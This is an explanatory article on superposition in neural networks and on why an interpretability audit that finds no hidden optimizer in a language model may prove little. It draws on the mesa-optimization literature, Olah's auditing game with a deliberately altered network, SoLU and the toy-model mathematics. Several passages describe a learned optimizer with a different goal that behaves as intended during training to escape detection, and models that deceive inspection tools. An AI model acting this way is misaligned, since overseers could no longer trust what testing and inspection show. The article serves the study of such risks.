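# Superposition in neural networks and what it means when no hidden optimizer is found

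## What a hidden optimizer is and why people looked for one in language models

In superposition, a neural network represents more features, or properties of its input, than it has dimensions. A single unit may then respond to several unrelated features, which makes the network harder to read. This matters to AI safety researchers who want to know whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, contains a hidden optimizer. A hidden optimizer is a process inside the trained network that searches among options for those that serve some objective, and that nobody has identified. Researchers who examine a model and find no such process may conclude that it has none, but how safe that conclusion is depends on how much of the model they could read.

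### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations on lists of numbers. The input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes through a series of layers that turn it into an answer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and each consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. In a common design, it then outputs the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise.

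A neuron that reads a two-pixel image might have a weight of 1 for the left pixel, a weight of −1 for the right pixel and a constant of −0.2. If the left pixel has brightness 0.9 and the right 0.1, the neuron's output, called its activation, is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If both pixels have brightness 0.9, the total is −0.2, and the neuron outputs 0 because the total is negative. A second neuron with the two weights swapped and the same constant outputs 0 for both images. The activation of the whole layer is the list of both outputs, which is (0.6, 0) for the first image and (0, 0) for the second.

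The first neuron responds to an edge with its bright side on the left. That property of the image is a feature, and researchers usually picture a feature as a direction in the space of activations. Here the space has one dimension per neuron, and "bright on the left" lies along the first neuron's axis. Some features don't line up with a single neuron. "An edge, whichever side is brighter" corresponds to the diagonal direction (1, 1), which a neuron in the next layer can detect by adding the two activations. The three neurons and the weights between them form a circuit, a connected set of features or neurons that carries out one computation.

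Real networks contain richer features, such as the detectors for cars, curves and floppy ears that interpretability researcher Chris Olah gives as examples in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Curve detectors appear in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and in more or less every other vision model that Olah and his colleagues had examined.

Engineers don't set a language model's weights by hand, but train the model by feeding it text and having it predict each next word (strictly, each next token, which is a word or a piece of one). After "Water boils at one hundred", the model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. If it gives the word that actually follows, "degrees", a probability of *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts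 every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The resulting weights predict well, but the engineers never specified the calculation those weights perform, and they don't know what it is when training ends.

### The definition of 2019

The weights might perform a search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A conventional chess program fits this definition because it generates possible moves, works out the resulting positions, scores them and plays the move with the best score. Gradient descent also fits because it searches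 among possible weights for ones with a low penalty.

Gradient descent is a search, and it may produce a network that runs its own search. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call gradient descent the base optimizer in this case and the network a mesa-optimizer, after a Greek word for "below". A mesa-optimizer is the network itself, and they warn against reading the name as a small agent living inside the model. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021), Hubinger conceded that optimization is notoriously hard to define and said that the paper deliberately used a mechanistic definition, one based on what happens inside the system.

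Neural networks can run searches. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a game-playing agent whose designers built a search over possible futures into the network. They also cite experiments in which recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, learned optimization algorithms from training alone. In 2019, it was an open question whether ordinary training would produce a planner that nobody had asked for.

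Programmers choose the objective that gradient descent optimizes, but they do not choose the objective of such a planner, and the worry is that the two may differ. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach the door in a maze, and every door it meets during training is red. Searching for doors and searching for red things therefore earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent that searches for red things will competently make its way to the wrong place. In the case that worries Hubinger and colleagues most, a capable optimizer with a different objective behaves during training as if it had the intended one. Tests of behaviour would then reveal little, which is a strong reason to look inside the network.

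### Optimized, goal-like and searching

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from running together three different properties of a network.

Every trained network was produced by optimization, but we can't infer from this whether the network itself optimizes. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well because a person searched for a shape that would do so. The cap itself doesn't search for anything. They put ordinary image classifiers in the same category.

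Goal-like behaviour also does not show that a system contains an optimizer. An observer could describe a thermostat as wanting to keep a room at 20 degrees, though it only switches a heater on and off. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal that an ideal observer would infer from a system's behaviour its "behavioural objective". They note that anything has one in this sense, even a bottle cap, whose objective is just to behave as it does.

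Whether a system runs a search, by contrast, depends on its internal structure. Two chess programs could play identical moves in every position, one by looking them up in a vast table and the other by exploring the game tree, and only the second would be an optimizer. In practice the distinction is less clear. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of a grandmaster with one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably relies on heuristics rather than an elaborate search, but years of slower searching shaped those heuristics. The post predicts that current networks look something like this, a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities.

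Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, went further in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, a 2021 forum post. He arranged strategies along a continuum from brute-force search, through search with shortcuts and methods like calculus that reach an answer directly, to a plain lookup table. He saw no principled place to draw the line. He also separated "mesa-searchers", which fit the 2019 definition, from the wider class of "mesa-controllers", which steer effectively towards an outcome by any means. He had introduced this distinction in 2020. Demski argued that if a searcher and a non-searching controller are equally effective, they are equally concerning. So even a proof that a model runs no search would not show that the model is safe, because it could still steer towards the wrong goal by other means.

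### Why the question came up for GPT

The 2019 paper drew its examples mostly from agents that act to earn rewards. Language models seemed different until 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a model trained on next-word prediction that could do much more than complete sentences. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, a popular account, says that many people had assumed ordinary AI could not reach dangerous levels, and that GPT-2, the image generator DALL-E and their successors made alignment researchers more concerned.

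In-context learning caught the attention of people who worried about hidden optimizers. If a prompt gives GPT-3 a few English words with their French translations, then one more English word, the model will usually supply the French without any change to its weights. *What is inner alignment?* observes that large language models pick up patterns from the input that they never saw in training, and that one can regard a prompt full of examples as a small learning problem posed inside the model. A learning algorithm is an optimizer under the 2019 definition, so perhaps gradient descent had already produced a hidden optimizer.

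A more modest explanation is that GPT-3 might recognise a list of translations as a task it already knows how to do. Its answers could still improve with more examples, just as forecasts can improve with more evidence when the forecaster only applies a fixed rule. A forecaster who knows that wet weather tends to last, for example, will raise the odds of rain tomorrow after one rainy day and raise them again after two. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is learning a task or recognising one.

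Another argument was that the next word often depends on words further on. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word after it, and the middle of a rhymed line depends on the word that will end it. A model that looked ahead would therefore predict somewhat better, and gradient descent reinforces whatever improves prediction. But habits, such as a sense of which words are easy to rhyme, could produce much of the same gain without planning.

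*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives reasons for and against expecting search in transformers, the network design that GPT models use. One reason to expect it is that search can be compact, since a program that works out good chess openings by exploring their consequences can be much shorter than a book that lists them. But a transformer passes information only upwards, from one layer to the next, which limits the number of steps it can take in sequence before it must output a word. And if a search needs the same subroutine many times for one prediction, the network has to learn a separate copy for each use. These constraints rule out many familiar search algorithms, though far from all. NicholasKees and janus thought transformers might run only a large collection of heuristics, with nothing worth calling a search, and they looked to interpretability research to settle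 the question.

Two months earlier, Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the alignment company Conjecture, had questioned the terms of the debate. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) argues that a GPT model does not seem to be an agent overall, although a suitable prompt will make it behave in goal-directed ways. Janus proposed thinking of the model as a simulator and of any agents in its output as things it simulates. As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains, earlier writers had debated for years which of several imagined AI designs would be safest, and Janus held that GPT matched none of them. On this view, if a model writes a story in which a burglar plans a break-in, the plan belongs to the burglar, and the next prompt may produce a character with opposite aims. The distinction is useful, but it does not settle what the network computes to write the burglar, and "Does GPT search?"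 is one of the questions that *Simulators* leaves open.

Demski was just as undecided. He thought planning ahead would be broadly useful for GPT-3, but he wrote in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that he had "no idea" whether the model searched internally, because people knew so little about its internal strategies.

Later work on other networks suggests that the question was reasonable. In *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner discusses his research on how chess-playing networks look ahead to future moves. Chess rewards look-ahead far more directly than next-word prediction does, so this research provides little evidence about GPT-3.

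### The inference

The argument at issue is short. Researchers have looked inside language models; they have seen no optimizer there; therefore there is none.

Before 2023 this was mostly implicit, and it would be unfair to attribute it to anyone by name. Some published remarks come near it. In the forum discussion *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT?*, the questioner listed the goals, utility functions and deceptive abilities that alignment researchers talk about, and said of GPT-3, "I see none of these things." But the questioner was judging GPT-3 as a huge model trained to predict text, without having examined its neurons, and asked for a demonstration that such concepts applied to it. Another participant replied by comparing GPT-3 with a graphing calculator. The participant argued that we can be confident a calculator has no goals because engineers programmed its calculations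 and we know what they are, whereas we know only that training rewarded GPT-3 for predicting words, so it might have goals already or acquire them as models grow. Hubinger and colleagues had written in 2019 that current systems certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, but their claim covered only dangerous ones, and they did not base it on an inspection of any network.

"Looking inside" can also mean several things. A researcher might record what individual neurons respond to, or trace a circuit from layer to layer. Another common method is the probe, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as an auxiliary classifier trained to detect a concept, chosen in advance, in the network's activations. Each method can find only the kinds of structure it was built to find. NicholasKees and janus saw that this makes a search process hard to detect. A person looking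 for one in a chess network would naturally look for a list of candidate moves. The network might instead search over threats that any good plan has to deal with, or store its candidates in a compressed form that a probe cannot read. In either case, the experiment would come back negative even though the network was searching.

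## Reading single neurons before September 2022

The most thorough early attempt to read a network neuron by neuron was on InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that thousands of hours of this work had convinced them that the typical neuron can be understood, though often not at first sight. They knew many researchers disagreed, and they offered their main claims as speculation: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits that people can study, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

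### What it took to explain a curve detector

A curve detector in InceptionV1 responds to a curved line or edge with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and its neighbours cover the other orientations. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern the input. When the researchers had a computer adjust an image until it made a neuron fire reliably, the image filled with curves. The photographs that most excited the neuron contained curves at the expected angle. Artificial drawings of curves also excited it, but straight lines and sharp corners did so only weakly. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing as the next one took over.

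The other three arguments come from the weights. A curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, with positive weights along the path of the curve and negative weights for curves that bend the opposite way. Its output feeds neurons that detect circles, spirals and other shapes made of curves. Finally, the researchers set the weights by hand, based on their account of how the detector works, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

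Even this evidence was better at showing what the neuron does than at ruling out other functions. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that a curve detector might in rare cases fire for something other than a curve, and they did not know what many of its smaller weights were for.

### Cats, cars and the first wording of superposition

Some neurons in InceptionV1 have no single meaning. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that a computer generates to excite this neuron contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't detecting some subtle shape the three share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. These neurons are a serious obstacle to tracing circuits. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider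 separately.

A car detector elsewhere in the network gave a clue to why such neurons form. It detects windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, and it seems to respond only to cars. In the next layer, the car feature was spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs, where Olah and colleagues had expected another pure car detector. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so the mixing did not look like a failure to tell them apart.

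They named this superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can distinguish them using the whole pattern of activations. This is geometrically possible because, although a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. In 2020 this was a reasonable guess based on a few examples, and in 2026 researchers reopened the question of how to interpret those examples.

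### Word senses as hidden directions

A similar idea had already appeared in research on words. A word vector is a list of numbers, often about 300 of them, that a program learns for each word from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. "Tie" has one vector, although it can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

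v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(clothing) + α₂ v(drawn match) + …

In their mathematical model, each sense's weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. If "tie" meant clothing in 300 of 400 occurrences and a drawn match in the other 100, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25.

They tested this by picking random pairs of unrelated words, replacing both members of each pair with one invented word throughout the text, and training new vectors. The equation predicts where each invented word's vector should lie. With ten pairs, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and learned vectors was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. It was still above 0.7 when the merged words made up about 90% of the vocabulary.

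Recovering the senses of a real word is harder, because there are infinitely many ways to split a single vector into a sum. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for one list of directions that would serve for every word, and allowed each word to use at most five of them. This method, called sparse coding, worked best with about 2,000 directions. That was far more than the 300 dimensions of the space, so the directions could not all be at right angles to one another. For "tie", one direction lay near "trousers" and "blouse", another near "scoreline" and "goalless", and a third near "wires" and "cables". The fifth, near "soprano" and "baritone", was a mistake, and the method often got the last one or two of a word's five directions wrong.

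Arora and colleagues also gave the program a word and 20 possible senses, some belonging to other words, and had it pick out the right ones. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about as well as non-native English speakers did. The result was encouraging for anyone hoping to untangle polysemantic neurons, but researchers can check a word's senses, such as the clothing sense of "tie", in a dictionary, and they have no comparable list of the features in a language model.

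### What an audit would have needed

Olah hoped that this kind of reading would make AI safer. Evan Hubinger, first author on the 2019 mesa-optimizer paper, described those hopes later that year in a forum post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, commented that the post described his views pretty accurately.

The first hope was that interpretability would give developers a "mulligan", a golfer's second try at a bad shot. Before releasing a model, they would examine it with every interpretability tool they had, and if it had learned something dangerous, they would discard it and train another. Olah did not want this to depend on luck, so his team practised with an auditing game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then had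 to work out the change from the network's internals, without looking at the images it got wrong.

An audit that could clear a model, not just sometimes catch a fault, would have needed much more than skilled players. Olah imagined translating the whole network into code that people could read, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. He thought this was possible if people were willing to inspect every neuron. Hubinger's account also makes an exception for models that actively try to deceive the tools, the case that had worried him most in the 2019 paper. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, asked how the auditors had fared in the game since then, and did not expect manual inspection of weights and neurons to scale.

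By 2021 the InceptionV1 work had made some progress towards the first requirement. In *Interpretability*, written for a call for research proposals from the funder Open Philanthropy, Olah estimated that people had reverse engineered about 30% of the network's neurons. Researchers understood far less of any other network, and nobody fully understood any nontrivial one. The largest circuit that anyone had worked out, the one for curves, had about 50,000 parameters (weights and constants). A language model with 50 billion parameters, a size that Anthropic was studying a year later, is a million times larger.

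Olah also warned that polysemantic neurons make it easier for an auditor to miss something important. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, an auditor will probably recognise bias. If a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites a neuron for cars, nurses and waterfalls, it is much less clear what the auditor should conclude.

His list of questions also included hidden optimizers. He wrote that understanding how language models learn from examples in a prompt might let researchers rule out mesa-optimization as the mechanism, or recognise it and raise the alarm. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) called in-context learning an obvious way for hidden optimization to occur in future, and left open whether it already did.

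The research was also not designed to settle the question soon. Olah preferred a rigorous account of a narrow part of a model to a looser account of the whole, and *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a reply to his text, leaned slightly further towards studying a tiny part in extreme detail. This is a sensible way to find out whether reverse engineering works at all, but it leaves nearly all of the model unexamined.

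### The SoLU experiment

Researchers understood language models less well than InceptionV1. A transformer contains attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons. Researchers had reverse engineered some very small transformers, but these had no MLP layers. They had struggled to do the same for full-size models because so many of the neurons seemed polysemantic.

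In June 2022 a team at the AI company Anthropic tried to build a transformer that would be easier to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, which turns a neuron's total into its output. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron's output depends only on its own total. The replacement, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

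Here x is the list of totals for the layer. The softmax function converts that list into positive shares that add up to 1, with by far the largest shares going to the largest totals. SoLU then multiplies each total by its share. The totals (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), because the large totals leave almost no share for the small ones.

SoLU also penalises features that are spread over several neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have magnitude 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) but the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whose magnitude is only 1. This pushes gradient descent towards giving a feature its own neuron.

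On its own, the change made the models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, as one would expect if superposition had been helping them. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed overall size, and the models performed about as well as ordinary ones.

To find out whether the neurons had become easier to read, the team randomly drew 60 neurons from the ordinary version and 60 from the SoLU version of each of five model sizes, from 1 layer to 64. Another 60 came from a model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, for a total of 660. The raters were some of the paper's own authors, and they did not know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages in which it fired strongly, with the firing marked in shades of red. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "the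 word *apple*" or "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons in groups of 60, which could easily be chance. The raters also applied different standards. One of the three was less willing to ignore weak firing and passed only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40%.

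Some of the explanations held up well. One neuron in the 1-layer SoLU model fires on base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The model was small enough for the researchers to read off the neuron's effect on the next word directly, and the neuron raised the probability of random-looking strings and lowered that of common English words. They had no such check for most neurons. The raters saw only passages in which the neuron fired, so they could not tell whether it stayed silent on most examples of the supposed pattern. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly.

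The researchers also suspected that SoLU had hidden some features. The extra LayerNorm scales up whatever SoLU has shrunk, so a feature spread thinly over many neurons could pass through SoLU as small activations and then be amplified. One researcher examined a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and sorted about a thousand examples of it firing, some taken before the LayerNorm and some after. Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the suspicion. Anyone who looked only at the tidier activations before the LayerNorm might wrongly believe that they understood every feature. The researchers took the pattern, in which performance fell when SoLU suppressed superposition and recovered when the LayerNorm let it back in, as the first real evidence for the superposition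 hypothesis, though only circumstantial.

### What "nothing found" could have meant

Suppose that in the summer of 2022 an auditor had applied the same quick test to GPT-3 and reported no sign of an optimizer. GPT-3 has millions of neurons, and checking one million at 90 seconds each would take 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work, so the auditor would have had to rely on a small sample. If GPT-3 resembled Anthropic's ordinary 64-layer model, the auditor would have found no explanation for about two thirds of that sample and would have had a plausible guess about what made the rest fire most strongly.

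Elhage and colleagues pointed out that even if teams of contractors labelled every neuron, nobody could make statements about the model as a whole without a way of organising the results. This matters especially for a search, because a search consists of parts working together. A chess program might have a neuron labelled "knight under attack" whether or not it searches.

The report would therefore have meant that none of the neurons the auditor could explain looked like part of a search. That is some evidence against an optimizer made of clean, easily labelled neurons, provided the sample included enough of them, but hardly any against one whose features are spread across polysemantic neurons. The 35% figure may also have overstated how interpretable the neurons were. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote that neurons in large language models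 seem rarely to correspond to clean features. They knew of no unambiguous demonstration that superposition happens in neural networks, so they built very small networks to demonstrate it.

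## The 2022 toy model that stores more features than it has dimensions

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so Elhage and colleagues made up their own features for *Toy Models of Superposition*. They generated artificial data, trained very small networks to compress it into a narrow hidden layer and reconstruct it, and then examined the weights to see where each feature was stored.

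### The data and the network

Each input is a list of *n* numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), each the value of one feature. A feature is present with probability *p*. If it is present, its value is a random number between 0 and 1, and otherwise its value is 0. The features are independent of one another. The sparsity *S* of the data is 1 − *p*, so features present in 5% of inputs have a sparsity of 0.95.

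These choices reflect what Elhage and colleagues believed about real data. Most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. They also believed that there are far more features to represent than a network has neurons, and that some features matter much more than others, so they gave each feature an importance, I, which sets how heavily training penalises mistakes about it.

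The network has *m* hidden dimensions, where *m* is smaller than *n*. Its weights form a table W with *m* rows and *n* columns, and it compresses the input by computing

h = Wx

Column *i* of the table, Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature *i*. The hidden layer h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. To rebuild the input, the network computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

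Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each feature's direction. This number is large when h points the same way as the feature, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The network then adds each feature's bias, a constant from the list b. Finally, ReLU, the rule from the two-pixel example, replaces negative numbers with zero.

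Gradient descent adjusts W and b to make this loss as small as possible on average:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

For comparison, the researchers also trained a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU. In the first experiment, both models had 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. The linear model always stored the five most important features at right angles and ignored the other fifteen. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was present in every input, but it stored more than five as features became rarer. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. Once features were rare enough, even the most important ones shared dimensions. A larger run with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

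### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is easy to work out by hand. It has two features, each with an importance of 1, and one hidden dimension, so h is a single number.

One option is to store the first feature and give up on the second. The weights are then W = (1, 0), and the network reads the first feature back perfectly. The best it can do for the second is to output that feature's average value, *p*/2, every time, by setting the bias to that number. The cost is therefore the variance of the second feature. Its square averages 1/3 when it is present and so *p*/3 over all inputs, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves

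*p*/3 − *p*²/4

The other option is to store both features as opposites, with W = (1, −1) and zero biases. Now h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the first feature has the value 0.8 and the second is absent, h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If only the second is present, again with the value 0.8, h is −0.8 and the outputs are 0 and 0.8. Both answers are exactly right. The network goes wrong only when the features appear together. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is 0.3 too low. The error on each output always equals the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. Two such errors cost 1/3, and the features appear together with probability *p*², so the average cost is

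*p*²/3

Storing both features in opposite directions gives a lower loss than storing only one whenever *p* is below 4/7. At *p* = 0.05, the loss is about 0.0160 with one feature stored and about 0.0008 with both, roughly a nineteenth as much.

None of this works without the ReLU. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8, a linear model with the same weights outputs 0.8 and −0.8, but the second output should be 0. No choice of weights gives a linear model a loss below *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

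In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a variant in which each feature is either 0 or 1. The best linear readout of h recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout recovers 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of it, or about 95% at *p* = 0.05. A linear probe that looks for a concept in a network's activations can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network has stored almost perfectly.

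### Feature benefit and interference

In larger networks, the same trade-off appears as two competing terms in the loss. Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier analysis of linear networks to show that the linear model's loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of a feature's direction. They call the first term feature benefit. It falls to zero when every feature has a direction of length 1, and it charges for every feature that the network leaves out. The second term is interference, which charges for every pair of directions that are not at right angles. For two equally important features in one dimension, leaving one out costs 1 + 0, and storing both as opposites costs 0 + 2. A linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

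To see what the ReLU changes, the researchers sorted the inputs by how many features are present. With five features and *p* = 0.05, about 77% of inputs contain no features, 20% contain exactly one, and only 2% contain more. The inputs with one feature therefore dominate the loss when features are rare. If that feature has the value 1, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

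The interference term now contains a ReLU, so a negative dot product adds nothing to it, which is why pairs of opposite directions work so well. A negative bias can make a small positive dot product harmless too. A bias of −0.1 removes a false reading of 0.05 and cuts one of 0.3 to 0.2, but it also takes 0.1 off every true reading, so the network has to lengthen its feature vectors to compensate.

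### Sharp transitions

A network can leave a feature out, store it in a shared dimension, or give it a dimension of its own. To map these outcomes, Elhage and colleagues returned to the case of two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied *p* from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest.

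The resulting map has three regions with mostly abrupt borders. A calculation based on three candidate arrangements, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), gives a similar map. The borders are abrupt because the comparison is between fixed alternatives. In the worked case, the two losses change smoothly with *p* but cross at 4/7, where the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. The researchers compare this to a phase change, such as ice melting.

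The crossing point falls as the second feature becomes less important. If that feature has importance *I* ≤ 1, the same arithmetic puts the crossing at *p* = 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*). A feature a tenth as important as its partner is therefore worth storing only if each feature appears in fewer than 16% of inputs, because storing it damages the more important one whenever they appear together.

In a comment published alongside the paper, Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved this case exactly for a network without biases. Some of the borders are less sharp than they first appeared, since the best weights can change gradually from one arrangement towards another. He also found an arrangement that the researchers had missed, which he called the "confused feature" regime. When both features are common and important, the best weights are about (0.71, 0.71), and the network outputs the average of the two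 features for each of them. This helps explain why no particular direction is better than another for dense data. Averaging gives a loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4, exactly the same as storing one feature and guessing the mean of the other.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Features can share dimensions in more ways when a network has more of them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. They counted the stored features by adding up the squared lengths of all the feature directions, since a stored feature contributes about 1 and an ignored one about 0. They divided 30 by this count to get the number of dimensions per stored feature. As the features became rarer, this ratio stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, rather than falling smoothly as they had expected. In that range, the networks stored about 60 features as 30 opposite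 pairs.

An average can hide differences between features, so the researchers also defined the dimensionality of a single feature:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including feature *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

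Five features in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon. Each direction is 72 degrees from two of the others and 144 degrees from the remaining two. The cosines of these angles are about 0.309 and −0.809, and their squares are about 0.095 and 0.655. The squares, including 1 for the feature's own direction, sum to 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2.5, or 2/5. The five dimensionalities add up to 2, the number of dimensions available.

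When the researchers plotted the dimensionality of every feature in the 30-dimensional networks, the points clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction matched a shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

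Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how repelling electrons arrange themselves on the surface of a sphere. A 30-dimensional network typically contains many small shapes, each in its own subspace at right angles to the rest, so a feature can interfere only with the few others in its shape.

Each shape fails on some inputs. In the triangle, every pair of directions has a dot product of −1/2, so the ReLU removes all interference when one feature is present. But if all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and h is 0. Shi and colleagues point out that no readout could then distinguish this input from an empty one. The triangle works well only because such inputs are rare.

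The shapes change when some features are rarer than others, or when some tend to appear together or apart. When the researchers made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the other four moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs. The network placed features that tended to appear together at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't, and merged them into a single direction if there was very little room. It placed features that never appeared together in opposite directions.

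Sharing dimensions also made the networks easier to fool. An attacker can make small changes to many features whose directions overlap with an important one, and these changes add up to a false reading of the important feature. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks.

### Why there is room for so many directions

The model can store two features in opposite directions, even though these are as far from perpendicular as possible, because a ReLU sets negative values to zero. Wide layers can also keep interference small by using directions that are all nearly perpendicular to each other.

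Coin tosses can show why high-dimensional spaces have so many nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose we create two directions in 10,000 dimensions by tossing a coin for each coordinate, using +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The cosine of the angle between them is the number of coordinates on which their signs agree, minus the number on which they differ, divided by 10,000. These two numbers nearly balance. They typically differ by about 100, so the cosine is about 0.01 in size. In three dimensions, there are too few coordinates for much to cancel.

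The cosine reaches 0.1 only if the signs agree on at least 5,500 coordinates, and the chance of an imbalance that large in either direction is below 1 in 10²¹. One could therefore draw about 70 billion directions before expecting one pair with a cosine beyond ±0.1. For a fixed tolerance ε, the number of directions grows at least as fast as e^(mε²/4).

A network can't use all of them freely, because interference adds up. Suppose every present feature has the value 1. If one feature is present, a typical false reading on any other is about 0.01. With 100 present, the errors partly cancel and typically reach 0.1, but with 10,000 present they are as large as the true values. A layer is therefore limited by the number of features that appear together. Elhage and colleagues borrowed a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a few measurements. Under certain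 conditions on the weights, and up to a constant factor, a layer with *m* dimensions can store at most *m*/(*p* ln(1/*p*)) features, where *p* is the probability that a feature is present. For a given *p*, this limit is proportional to *m*. It rises as features become rarer, and cutting *p* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises it nearly sevenfold.

### Polysemantic neurons

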